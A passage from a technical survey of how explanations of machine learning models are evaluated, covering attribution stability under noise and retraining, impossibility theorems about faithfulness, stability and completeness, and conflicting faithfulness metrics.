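which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart. On a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every tested input on two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs on the other two. DiCE, a counterfactual method that can also score features, did worst apart from the random baseline.

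This measure penalises correct ties. Exact Shapley values for the loan applicant have a k of only 2, because savings and guarantor always get equal values. A method that always returned (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would have a k of 3, although it wrongly ranks savings above the guarantor.

### Telling real changes from noise

A change in an explanation means little if rerunning the method on the same input would have changed it by as much. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, checks for this in an experiment on census data, where a random forest predicts whether people earn over $50,000. Patel replaces each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the model, and measures how much the attribution for age changes for 120 people. Patel also runs each method repeatedly on unchanged inputs to get a noise floor for comparison.

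SHAP's attribution for age moved by more than its noise floor, the variation between repeated runs, under all six ways of banding the ages. LIME's did so under only two. Without the noise floor, a reader could have mistaken LIME's changes under the other four for effects of the banding. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats, but SHAP used more computation. Each SHAP explanation took 60,000 model evaluations (1,500 sets of features with 40 background records each), compared with 5,000 for LIME.

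Patel proves that, for SHAP, grouping ages into bands inside the model is equivalent to explaining the original model on banded inputs. Using three bands changed people's ages by an average of 6.4 years, so SHAP was explaining a different input, and a different explanation may well be correct. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but 45% to 94% had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age without any change of class. The order of the features hardly changed, so the same explanations would have passed a stability test based on rankings.

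The noise also depends on the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) calculated the VSI for explanations of two classifiers, a neural network and a set of boosted trees. LIME's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the paper's own method.

### Retrained models

Training a model usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Let f_s be the model that results from random seed s. We can then define stability under retraining as

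average over pairs of seeds s and t of sim( φ(f_s, x), φ(f_t, x) ),

where sim is a measure of similarity such as rank correlation. The comparison should cover only inputs on which the models agree, and it needs a noise floor if the explanation method is itself random.

Consider a bank where the customers with an income are exactly those with savings. One training run might produce a model that uses only income, and another a model that uses only savings. They make the same decision about every customer, but their correct attributions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Low stability here is a fact about the training process, and no faithful explanation of the two functions could remove it. (The next section covers a theorem about correlated features and a survey of how often they cause this.)

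The 1990s consistency criterion would not detect the difference, because "income, so approve" and "savings, so approve" agree on every customer of this bank.

### Three chest X-ray models

A ranking of models by the stability of their explanations may also depend on the explanation method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) argues that claims of stability are scientifically invalid unless researchers either check them with several methods or limit them to one.

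Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The networks' pretrained layers stayed fixed for the first ten passes through the training data, and some of them could change during the next ten. Elangovan and Ting compared the saliency maps after pass 8 with those after pass 19, using only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They gave rarer classes extra weight so that common ones didn't dominate the averages.

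They made the maps with LayerCAM, which weights each location by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++, which weights whole feature maps using higher-order gradients. Their main measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. They also calculated the correlation between the two maps. For both measures, higher values mean greater stability.

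| Network | Final accuracy | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.936 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.973 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.973 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by IoU under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks trade places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal. The gap between methods is much larger for some diseases. InceptionV3's IoU on COVID-19 images falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

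Ranking the networks by correlation instead of IoU changes their order more than changing the method does. ResNet50V2, which Elangovan and Ting describe as a universal failure, has the highest correlation under both methods. InceptionV3 has the best IoU and the worst correlation under LayerCAM. Reports on the stability of these networks therefore have to name the metric as well as the method.

Three networks are enough to show that a ranking under one method need not hold under another, because that takes only one counterexample. General stability therefore can't be inferred from one method alone. Three networks are not enough to show how often rankings change. Both methods use gradients, and all the networks are of one broad type. The significance tests compare images, so they can't show whether the ranking would hold if the networks were retrained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026)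 compared four tree-based models on three business datasets and found much the same overall pattern with LIME as with SHAP. Random forests had the most stable LIME explanations on all three datasets.

Elangovan and Ting also recommend DenseNet201 where explanations are critical, because its IoU hardly depends on the method, and suggest that its dense connections may be the reason. But maps that describe a network should change as it improves, so DenseNet201's maps may also have changed less because it learned less in the second phase. It ended with an error rate of 6.4%, more than twice the 2.7% of the other two networks.

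They propose that benchmarks report how much a model's stability score S varies between methods:

σ² = average over methods of (S − mean of S)².

The variance across methods is about 0.00002 for DenseNet201 and 0.0045 for InceptionV3. A model with equally bad scores under every method would have a variance of 0, so the variance is only useful alongside the scores.

### Constant explanations

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes has the lowest possible sensitivity. If a method returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every applicant and every model, its Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity are 0, its VSI is 1, and retraining has no effect on it. An edge detector that ignores the network would draw the same outlines after pass 8 and pass 19, giving an IoU of 1, and would score higher than every result in the chest X-ray experiment. The equivalent for rationales is to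 name every feature, since there are then no features left to add.

Separability, a property in one of the taxonomies that Gawantka and colleagues discuss, requires different inputs to have different explanations. This excludes constant explanations, but it also excludes giving four different loan applicants the explanation "no income, so refuse", even though it correctly explains all four refusals. Whether an explanation should differ between two inputs depends on what the model does with them, so a stability score needs to be accompanied by a test of faithfulness.

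## Which properties can hold together

Several theorems show that certain combinations of the four properties are impossible for any explanation method. These theorems all depend on exact definitions, and a small change to a definition or assumption often removes the conflict.

### Ranking correlated features

At the bank where income and savings always go together, retraining can replace a model that uses only income with one that uses only savings. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. They start from an attribution method that gives each feature j a global importance φⱼ(f) ≥ 0 in each model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value. Writing j ≻ k for "j ranks above k", they define the three properties as

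faithful to f: j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f),

stable: the same ranking applies to every model that training can produce,

complete: for every two features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

"Complete" here means that there are no ties, and has nothing to do with attributions that add up.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, named after a film in which witnesses contradict one another. For any two features in the same correlated group, there must be models f and f′ with

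φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′).

Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Completeness means it puts one of the two features first, say j ≻ k, and stability means the same order applies to f′. But k is more important than j in f′, so faithfulness requires k ≻ j, which is a contradiction. At the bank, a ranking that puts income first is wrong about the model that uses savings, and the reverse ranking is wrong about the other model.

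The proof is correct, but under these definitions it doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to f already requires j ≻ k, and faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, so no single ranking can be faithful to both models, even if rankings are allowed to leave pairs undecided. Completeness matters only if faithfulness is weakened to allow a ranking to report a tie but not to reverse the model's order. Caraker and colleagues' slogan, "pick two", depends on this weaker version.

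The Rashomon property is plausible when two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping a model's two inputs then produces an equally accurate model with the two importances exchanged. Correlation alone is not enough, because if savings were just a noisy record of income, income might be the more important feature in every good model, and the conflict would disappear for that pair. The conflict also disappears if training always produces the same model, or if the training algorithm has a built-in bias toward one of the features.

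Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and it needs no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. Their estimates of how severe the problem is do need more. For gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, they assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. They also assume that whichever feature the first tree picks takes most of the signal it shares with its partner. With T trees and a correlation of ρ, the two features then get

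T / (2 − ρ²) and (1 − ρ²) T / (2 − ρ²)

splits, so the ratio of their importances is 1/(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.26. The measured ratios at that correlation ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth, so the prediction was two to four times too high. The paper describes such results as order-of-magnitude predictions. For Lasso the predicted ratio is infinite, because Lasso keeps one feature of a correlated group and drops the others. For random forests, whose trees train independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Retraining a large forest may still reverse the order of two features, but their importances will be so close that the reversal hardly matters.

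### Averaging over retrained models

Their remedy, called DASH, is to train M models with different random seeds and average each feature's importance:

φ̄ⱼ = (1/M) × [ φⱼ(f₁) + … + φⱼ(f_M) ].

If half of the bank's models use only income and half use only savings, both features average 1/2, and DASH reports a tie. It becomes stable by giving up completeness. In practice the two averages are rarely exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features by its standard error and treat the order as unsettled if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96.

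Their formula for the number of models is 2.71 × σ²/Δ², where Δ is the real difference between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If σ is twice Δ, this gives 11 models. They report that with 25 or more models, fewer than 1% of comparisons reverse.

DASH leaves the bank's own model unchanged and describes what the training procedure tends to learn, which can mislead an applicant. If the bank uses the model that depends only on income, a refused customer who hears that savings matter equally may save for a year and be no closer to a loan. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining a class of models, but they also give the example of a lender whose legally required reasons for refusal change when it retrains its model. If the reasons are supposed to describe the model that made the decision, they should change when a new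 model works differently.

They also found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They regard this as a lower bound, because the survey had a statistical power of only 32% at their 10% threshold. The survey result is a measurement, so it doesn't depend on the theorem or on the extra assumptions about gradient boosting. It gives anyone who publishes a ranking from a single model good reason to retrain the model a few times first.

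### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

Completeness and linearity can hold together, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* as a proof that they cannot. That paper is about what a person can learn from a method that has both.

Here, "complete" means additive completeness. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

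Suppose a bank's score depends only on an applicant's savings, in thousands of dollars. The baseline is 0 and the applicant has 3. Any complete and linear method must then give savings a credit equal to the score at 3 minus the score at 0. Here are three possible models, with straight lines between the points:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Score at 3 | Score at 4 | Attribution for savings of 3 | Effect of saving a little more |
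|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | score rises |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | score falls |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | score rises |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but the applicant should do opposite things under the two models. Models A and C are identical from 2 upwards, yet their attributions differ. A reader could take model C's zero to mean that savings don't matter.

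The general proof works in the same way. It fixes any behaviour near the input and then bends the model further away, where the baseline lies, until the attribution takes whatever value one likes. For any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, there are therefore two models with identical attributions. The theorem expresses this in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between the two behaviours. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with one behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models with the other. For every such test,

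specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin does equally well, with 1/2 for both. The theorem requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to include the bent functions. Reasonably large neural networks are flexible enough.

People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. In a study of clinical trials, researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Model C shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

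Because the two probabilities are for the worst possible model, the theorem alone doesn't show that attributions mislead people about typical models. But the paper also proves that for the simple family of models a·xⁿ − x, where a is random, between 25% and 50% of the time the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the slope under certain baselines.

The paper also tests trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. The two tasks were to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was probably harsh, because each feature was a single pixel.

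Linear models escape the theorem, since all of these methods recover their behaviour exactly. Gradients escape it for very small changes. The paper's own recommendation is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model directly. Suppose the question is whether moving one feature by up to δ changes the output by at least ε, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. Then n random queries detect a real effect with probability

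1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report a false one. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and for ten features it is about 20,000 queries.

### Slopes and totals

Completeness also conflicts with a kind of stability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider models made of linear pieces, as many neural networks are. On each piece the output is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They call a saliency map weakly dependent on the input if it is the same everywhere on a piece, so that w and b alone determine it. Gradients have this property.

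This definition of completeness is broader than additive completeness. It requires only that some formula, not necessarily a sum, gives the output from the map and the input. If there is a baseline, the formula must give the difference between the two outputs from the two inputs and their maps.

They prove that no saliency map can have both properties in general, by counting parameters. With D features, a linear piece has D weights and one constant, but a map has only D numbers. Two different pieces must therefore share a map, and anyone who computes the output from that map will get the same answer for both pieces, although their outputs differ. (The argument needs the map to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise a method could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.)

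For example, min(x, 1) and min(x, 1.5) both have slope 1 at the baseline x = 0 and slope 0 at the input x = 2, but between those points the first function rises by 1 and the second by 1.5.

Integrated gradients keeps completeness and gives up weak dependence. In an example from Srinivas and Fleuret, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ while both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ once both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

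| Input | Slopes at the input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The order reverses while the slopes stay the same, which they call counter-intuitive. But the attributions correctly account for the whole change from the baseline, because x₂ had the larger slope along the first part of the path. The slopes are also correct, but for the effect of a small further change.

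The conflict disappears if the network has no constants, or if the baseline and the input lie on the same piece, because the constant then cancels out. Srinivas and Fleuret also avoid it with full-gradients, which give credit to the constants inside the network as well as to the features. For example, min(x, 1) can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which has two constants. At x = 2, the constant in front gets a credit of 1, the other constant and the feature get 0, and the credits add up to the output. For images, they merge all these credits into a single picture, which again cannot have both properties.

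*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* strengthens the result for methods that are both complete and linear. Such methods cannot even come close to weak dependence, because if they did, a person could use the attributions to learn about the slopes.

### Reasons drawn from a sample

Properties of rules can also conflict. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, proposed axioms for explaining why a model assigns a class. Success requires that at least one explanation always exists. Coherence requires that reasons for different classes contradict each other, so that no possible input matches both. They found that explainers that work from a sample of inputs violate the axiom that prevents incorrect explanations. They regard this family of explainers as an abstraction of LIME and Anchors.

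Cooper and Amgoud illustrate coherence with a model that decides whether animals are mammals. If the explanation for classifying a mouse as a mammal is that it feeds its young milk, and the explanation for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal is that it lays eggs, then a platypus fits both explanations. The model puts the platypus in only one class, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong.

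Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, proved that this can be unavoidable. They consider minimal reasons, meaning abductive explanations that only have to hold for the sample. No method that returns only such reasons can guarantee both success and coherence. A proof in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* needs only three inputs with two features, which we can read as animals:

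| Animal | Lays eggs | Gives milk | Class | Minimal reasons in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | no | yes | mammal | gives milk |
| eagle | yes | no | bird | lays eggs |
| guppy | no | no | fish | lays no eggs and gives no milk |

The guppy is a fish that bears live young and gives no milk, so "lays no eggs" cannot be a reason for the mouse's classification and "gives no milk" cannot be a reason for the eagle's. The only minimal reason left is "gives milk" for the mouse and "lays eggs" for the eagle. Success requires the method to return both reasons, but coherence forbids this because an animal could both lay eggs and give milk.

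The conflict cannot arise when the reasons hold for the full input space. If giving milk guaranteed "mammal" and laying eggs guaranteed "bird", an animal that did both would belong to two classes, but a model gives each input only one class. A sample may contain no such animal, so both reasons can hold. If we add the platypus as a mammal, the sample covers all four combinations of the two features. "Lays eggs" now has a counterexample, and the eagle's minimal reason becomes "lays eggs and gives no milk", which contradicts "gives milk".

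The eagle's explanation has changed even though the eagle and the model are the same. *Axiomatic Characterisations* proves that this cannot always be prevented either. A method that always returns valid minimal reasons from a sample cannot guarantee that it will keep those reasons when the sample grows. It also cannot guarantee that a larger sample will add no new ones.

Amgoud and colleagues respond by giving up either success or coherence. They define two reasons as conflicting if the reasons support different classes and some input could match both, then select sets of reasons without conflicts. In the example, one such set leaves out the mouse's reason and another leaves out the eagle's. In their experiments, the methods that guaranteed coherence still explained a substantial share of the inputs.

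A method can also keep both and give up minimality. The simplest such method repeats the whole input as its explanation, which is always coherent but useless. *Axiomatic Characterisations* tries two better methods on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. One keeps every reason that conflicts with no other possible reason, and its explanation for an antelope lists 14 features. The other fits a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole sample, then explains the tree. It explains the antelope with "gives milk" and a crow with "gives no milk and has feathers". These explanations are short and coherent, but they may be false of the model for animals outside the sample, where the tree and the model can disagree.

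*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* gives a similar analysis for counterfactuals. It lists nine axioms, finds seven sets of them that no explainer can satisfy together, and derives five types of counterfactual. One of the seven sets requires that every decision has an explanation, that the explanation contains only new feature values, and that those values change the decision for anyone who has them. For the refused loan applicant (1,0,0), the possible new values are no income, savings and a guarantor, and the model still refuses someone with all three. Savings would get this applicant the loan, but they wouldn't help a person without an income.

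### Robustness and faithfulness

Whether faithfulness conflicts with robustness, meaning stability under small changes to the input, depends on how faithfulness is measured, though many researchers expect a trade-off. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), a metric that Tan and Tian proposed in 2023 amounts to matching the model's gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian noise and the comparison uses Euclidean distance. By that standard, a faithful explanation must change abruptly wherever the gradient does.

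The function min(x, 1) has a gradient of 1 at x = 0.9 and 0 at x = 1.1. Suppose we choose explanations a and b for these two inputs by minimising

(a − 1)² + b² + λ (a − b)²,

where the first two terms penalise departures from the gradient and λ sets the importance of robustness. The best choices are a = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) and b = λ/(1 + 2λ):

| λ | a | b | Squared error against the gradients | Gap between a and b |
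|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

As λ grows, both explanations approach 1/2, the constant explanation that Subhash and colleagues warn can result from naively minimising sensitivity. The example also shows a practical difficulty that *Transparent Trade-offs* points out: a method has to choose many explanations together, because the best explanation for one input depends on those for its neighbours.

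The conflict disappears with other measures. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.9 and 1 for the same two inputs, so its output changes little, and it also has zero infidelity under deletion.

When an explanation is less stable than it needs to be, smoothing it may improve both its stability and its faithfulness. In an appendix to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), Yeh and colleagues define robust infidelity as the worst infidelity over small changes to the input. They prove a lower bound on it that grows with the gap between the explanation's sensitivity and the model's, so an explanation that is much more sensitive than its model must have high robust infidelity. Subhash and colleagues report that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness but is guaranteed to increase it under some assumptions.

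*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested a smoothing method called MeTFA. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanation methods on the usual metrics, but significantly raised it on robust versions of those metrics, which the paper itself proposed. The paper suggests that unsmoothed explanations may score well on the usual metrics by fitting fragile features or artefacts. But if the model relies on fragile features, a faithful explanation should include them, so the robust metrics may give higher scores to explanations that leave out features the model uses.

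*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that stable attributions, meaning ones that change continuously with the input, can fail to show people how to get a better decision. Suppose a model accepts a number x only if it is at least 1 or at most −1. The shortest way to acceptance is to increase x from 0.1, but to decrease it from −0.1. If a positive attribution means "increase x" and a negative one means "decrease x", a continuous attribution must equal 0 somewhere between those inputs. There it gives no advice, although the model still rejects the input. An explanation that can change abruptly, or offer both directions, avoids the problem.

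### Why the theorems do not combine

Most of these results concern something called completeness, faithfulness or stability, and it is tempting to merge them into one law that explanations can never have all three. But the words mean different things:

| Source | "Complete" | What counts as faithful or correct | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caraker and colleagues | There are no ties between features | The ranking has the same order as the model's attributions | The ranking, after retraining |
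| *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* | The attributions sum to a difference in output | The attribution reveals how the model behaves near the input | – |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | The output can be computed from the map | – | The map, within a linear piece |
| Amgoud and Ben-Naim | Every feature value that a class requires appears in its reasons | Reasons for different classes contradict each other | – |
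| *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* | The list includes every reason without a counterexample in the sample | The reason has no counterexample in the sample | The reasons, when the sample grows |
| *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* | – | The explanation matches the model's behaviour, for example its gradient | The explanation, for similar inputs |

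The Shapley values of the loan applicant with all three features, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), are complete as a sum but incomplete as a ranking, because savings and the guarantor tie. The ranking "income, savings, guarantor" is complete in Caraker and colleagues' sense, but it has no numbers to add up. A proof that one kind of completeness conflicts with some property therefore does not show that the other kind does.

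Definitions of faithfulness vary even more. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking faithful if it matches the order of the attributions, whether or not the attributions describe the model well. A method that returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every model never reverses the order of two features, so the Rashomon property fails, and a ranking based on it is faithful, stable and complete by their definitions. The same attributions are useless by the standard of *Impossibility Theorems*, because they cannot help anyone tell one model from another.

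Some good explanations also violate the supposed general law. One example is the attribution (3, 1) for the model 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), with independent features and a baseline of (0, 0). This attribution sums to the output, ranks the two features without a tie, equals the gradient and predicts the effect of every deletion exactly. With enough data, retraining should not reverse the order of the features.

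## How unsettled definitions affect comparisons of explanation methods

Researchers usually choose between explanation methods by comparing their scores on some metric. The names of the properties are as unsettled for metrics as they are in the theorems, so two papers that both report the faithfulness of SHAP may have measured different things. Metrics that seem to measure the same property also often rank the same methods differently.

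### One property under several names

Several reviews have tried to organize the vocabulary, but their lists differ. Bhatt and colleagues judge attributions by three criteria. Subhash and colleagues collected formulas from five years of papers at two large machine learning conferences and from other work, and found that almost all fell into four groups. Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed 300 papers and list twelve properties. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), the review behind DFKI's catalogue of metrics, lists seven. In the table, a dash means that a list has no separate entry for the property.

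| What the explanation should do | Bhatt and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match how the model works | faithfulness | faithfulness or fidelity | correctness | fidelity |
| Include all of the model's reasoning | – | – | completeness | fidelity |
| Stay similar for similar inputs | low sensitivity | robustness or sensitivity | continuity | continuity |
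| Stay the same when the method runs again | – | – | consistency | consistency |
| Be short and simple | low complexity | complexity or compactness | compactness, covariate complexity | parsimony |
| Fit what people expect | – | – | coherence | plausibility |
| Be equally good for different groups of people | – | homogeneity | – | – |

The opposite problem, one term with several meanings, is harder to notice:

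| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Running the method again gives the same explanation (Nauta and colleagues) | Inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction (Dasgupta and colleagues) |
| Sensitivity | How much the explanation moves when the input changes (Bhatt and colleagues) | A feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero attribution (an axiom listed by Sarpong and Commey) |
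| Coverage | Every input gets an explanation (Dembinsky and colleagues) | The share of inputs that meet a rule's conditions (Ribeiro and colleagues) |
| Completeness | The explanation includes all of the model's reasoning (Nauta and colleagues) | The attributions sum to a difference in output (Sundararajan and colleagues) |

Sensitivity is a fault in the first sense and a requirement in the second, so a reader told that a method "has sensitivity" can't tell whether that is a strength or a weakness.

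Even when two papers agree on a name and its general meaning, their formulas may conflict. Bhatt and colleagues credit their idea of faithfulness to Yeh and colleagues. The attribution (100, 0, 0) gets a perfect score on Bhatt and colleagues' correlation when a test deletes single features, but it has an infidelity of 3,267 on Yeh and colleagues' measure.

Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 articles, read 866 in full, and found 362 that proposed a new metric or a new variant of one. They sorted these metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly and three more measure it partly, but only two measure consistency and two measure coverage. Few of the metrics have a threshold for what counts as a good explanation.

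The lack of a common vocabulary made the review harder. Keyword searches of three databases led directly to only six of the 362 articles, and the researchers found 317 of the others by following citations. This difference is partly because they used the keyword searches to find earlier surveys, but they chose this approach because authors share no terms that a search could rely on.

The reviews also disagree about which properties to treat as one. Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness because they consider the two too closely linked to evaluate separately. Kulesza and colleagues treat them as separate dimensions, and Gupta and colleagues score each separately, although they define them more narrowly.

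The largest of the 41 groups, with 119 articles, compares explanations with a known or supposed right answer, often a set of features that people marked as relevant. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such comparisons tend to measure plausibility instead of fidelity. If people marked the boats in a set of images but the model recognises boats by the water around them, a truthful explanation highlights the water and gets a low score.

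### Three causes of disagreement

Metrics can rank explanations differently for at least three reasons, and a low correlation between two metrics doesn't show which reason applies.

The metrics may measure different properties under the same name. In the faulty scale example, an attribution that gives half the credit to the correction correctly describes the model but not the data. A metric that compares attributions with the model will therefore score it differently from one that compares them with the data, even if both are computed carefully.

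Papers may also measure the same property with different settings, such as the baseline, the perturbation or the number of deleted features. On the loan model, the attribution (1, 0, 0) scores better on infidelity than the Shapley values when the test deletes single features, but worse when it deletes each of the seven non-empty sets of features equally often.

The remaining cause is measurement error. Suppose an evaluator wants the result for all seven deletions but only has time to test three, drawn at random. The attribution (1, 0, 0) is wrong about just one deletion, the joint loss of savings and guarantor. Of the 35 possible samples of three, 20 leave out that deletion and make (1, 0, 0) look perfect, so the evaluator picks the wrong attribution four times out of seven. Testing all seven deletions removes the error, but it can't settle whether the test should delete features one at a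 time or in sets.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish much the same three sources and argue that faithfulness metrics differ mainly because of the second, counting the interpretation of the explanation as one of the settings. This conclusion depends partly on which metrics they consider, because their template leaves out ROAR and any test of the model's internal steps. The template also excludes disputes about whether an explanation should match the function, the internal steps or the data, so the first source may be more common in the wider literature than among their eight metrics.

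### Reliability tests on image metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed tests from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological tests measure people. They trained a convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then made saliency maps for all 10,000 test images with four methods: absolute gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance backwards through the network) and a version of SHAP. As a control, they used an edge detector, which ignores the network.

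One of their metrics was the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average fall in the network's score as they removed up to 100 pixels one after another. A large area is good if they removed the most relevant pixels first, and a small area is good if they removed the least relevant first. The other metric, which they call faithfulness, is the correlation between a pixel's attribution and the fall in score when only that pixel is removed. To remove a pixel, they replaced it with either the average colour of the dataset or a random colour.

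When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. Only the replacement colour differed, so this is a clear case of the second cause.

When the least relevant pixels were painted over first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so its success shows that the metric measures something besides faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps do well because they give low relevance to flat areas of colour, and painting over those areas removes little information.

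Another reason they found was that SHAP and gradient times input give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class. The test treated the most negative pixels as the least relevant and deleted them first. This should have raised the network's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images, so it could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than random deletion.

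Tomsett and colleagues then calculated how closely pairs of metrics agreed across images. These are the rank correlations, with the average colour as the replacement unless the row states otherwise:

| Pair of metrics | Absolute gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness and least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
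| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most relevant first, random colours and average colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The third row is hard to interpret because low scores are good when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and the paper doesn't mention reversing them. If the scores weren't reversed, the 0.77 for SHAP indicates conflict, since SHAP did well by one order on the images where it did badly by the other. This may be because the network loses confidence quickly on some images, whichever pixels are removed.

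They also asked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. For this they used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and for faithfulness, with the edge detector left out, alpha was below 0.1.

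A low alpha is a reason not to predict the best method for a new image from an average score. It isn't proof of measurement error, because one method may really work better on frogs and another on ships. Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores depended on the image's class, and they concede that the sources of inconsistency are very hard to separate. They studied one network and present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted two of their reliability tests.

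### Real and random explanations of text

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) open *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* with an example in which two metrics rank the same explanations differently. A convolutional network classified the sentiment of a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and four methods explained the result. Word omission, which deletes one word at a time, ranked first on sufficiency, and LIME ranked last. The two swapped places on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the classification changes, while the other two methods kept their ranks.

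To find out which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues defined diagnosticity as the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = Pr[ F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v ].

Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so one study paired each real explanation with one made of random numbers and assumed that the real one was more faithful. The study tested six faithfulness metrics on two models, the language model BERT and a convolutional network, and three text datasets, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset.

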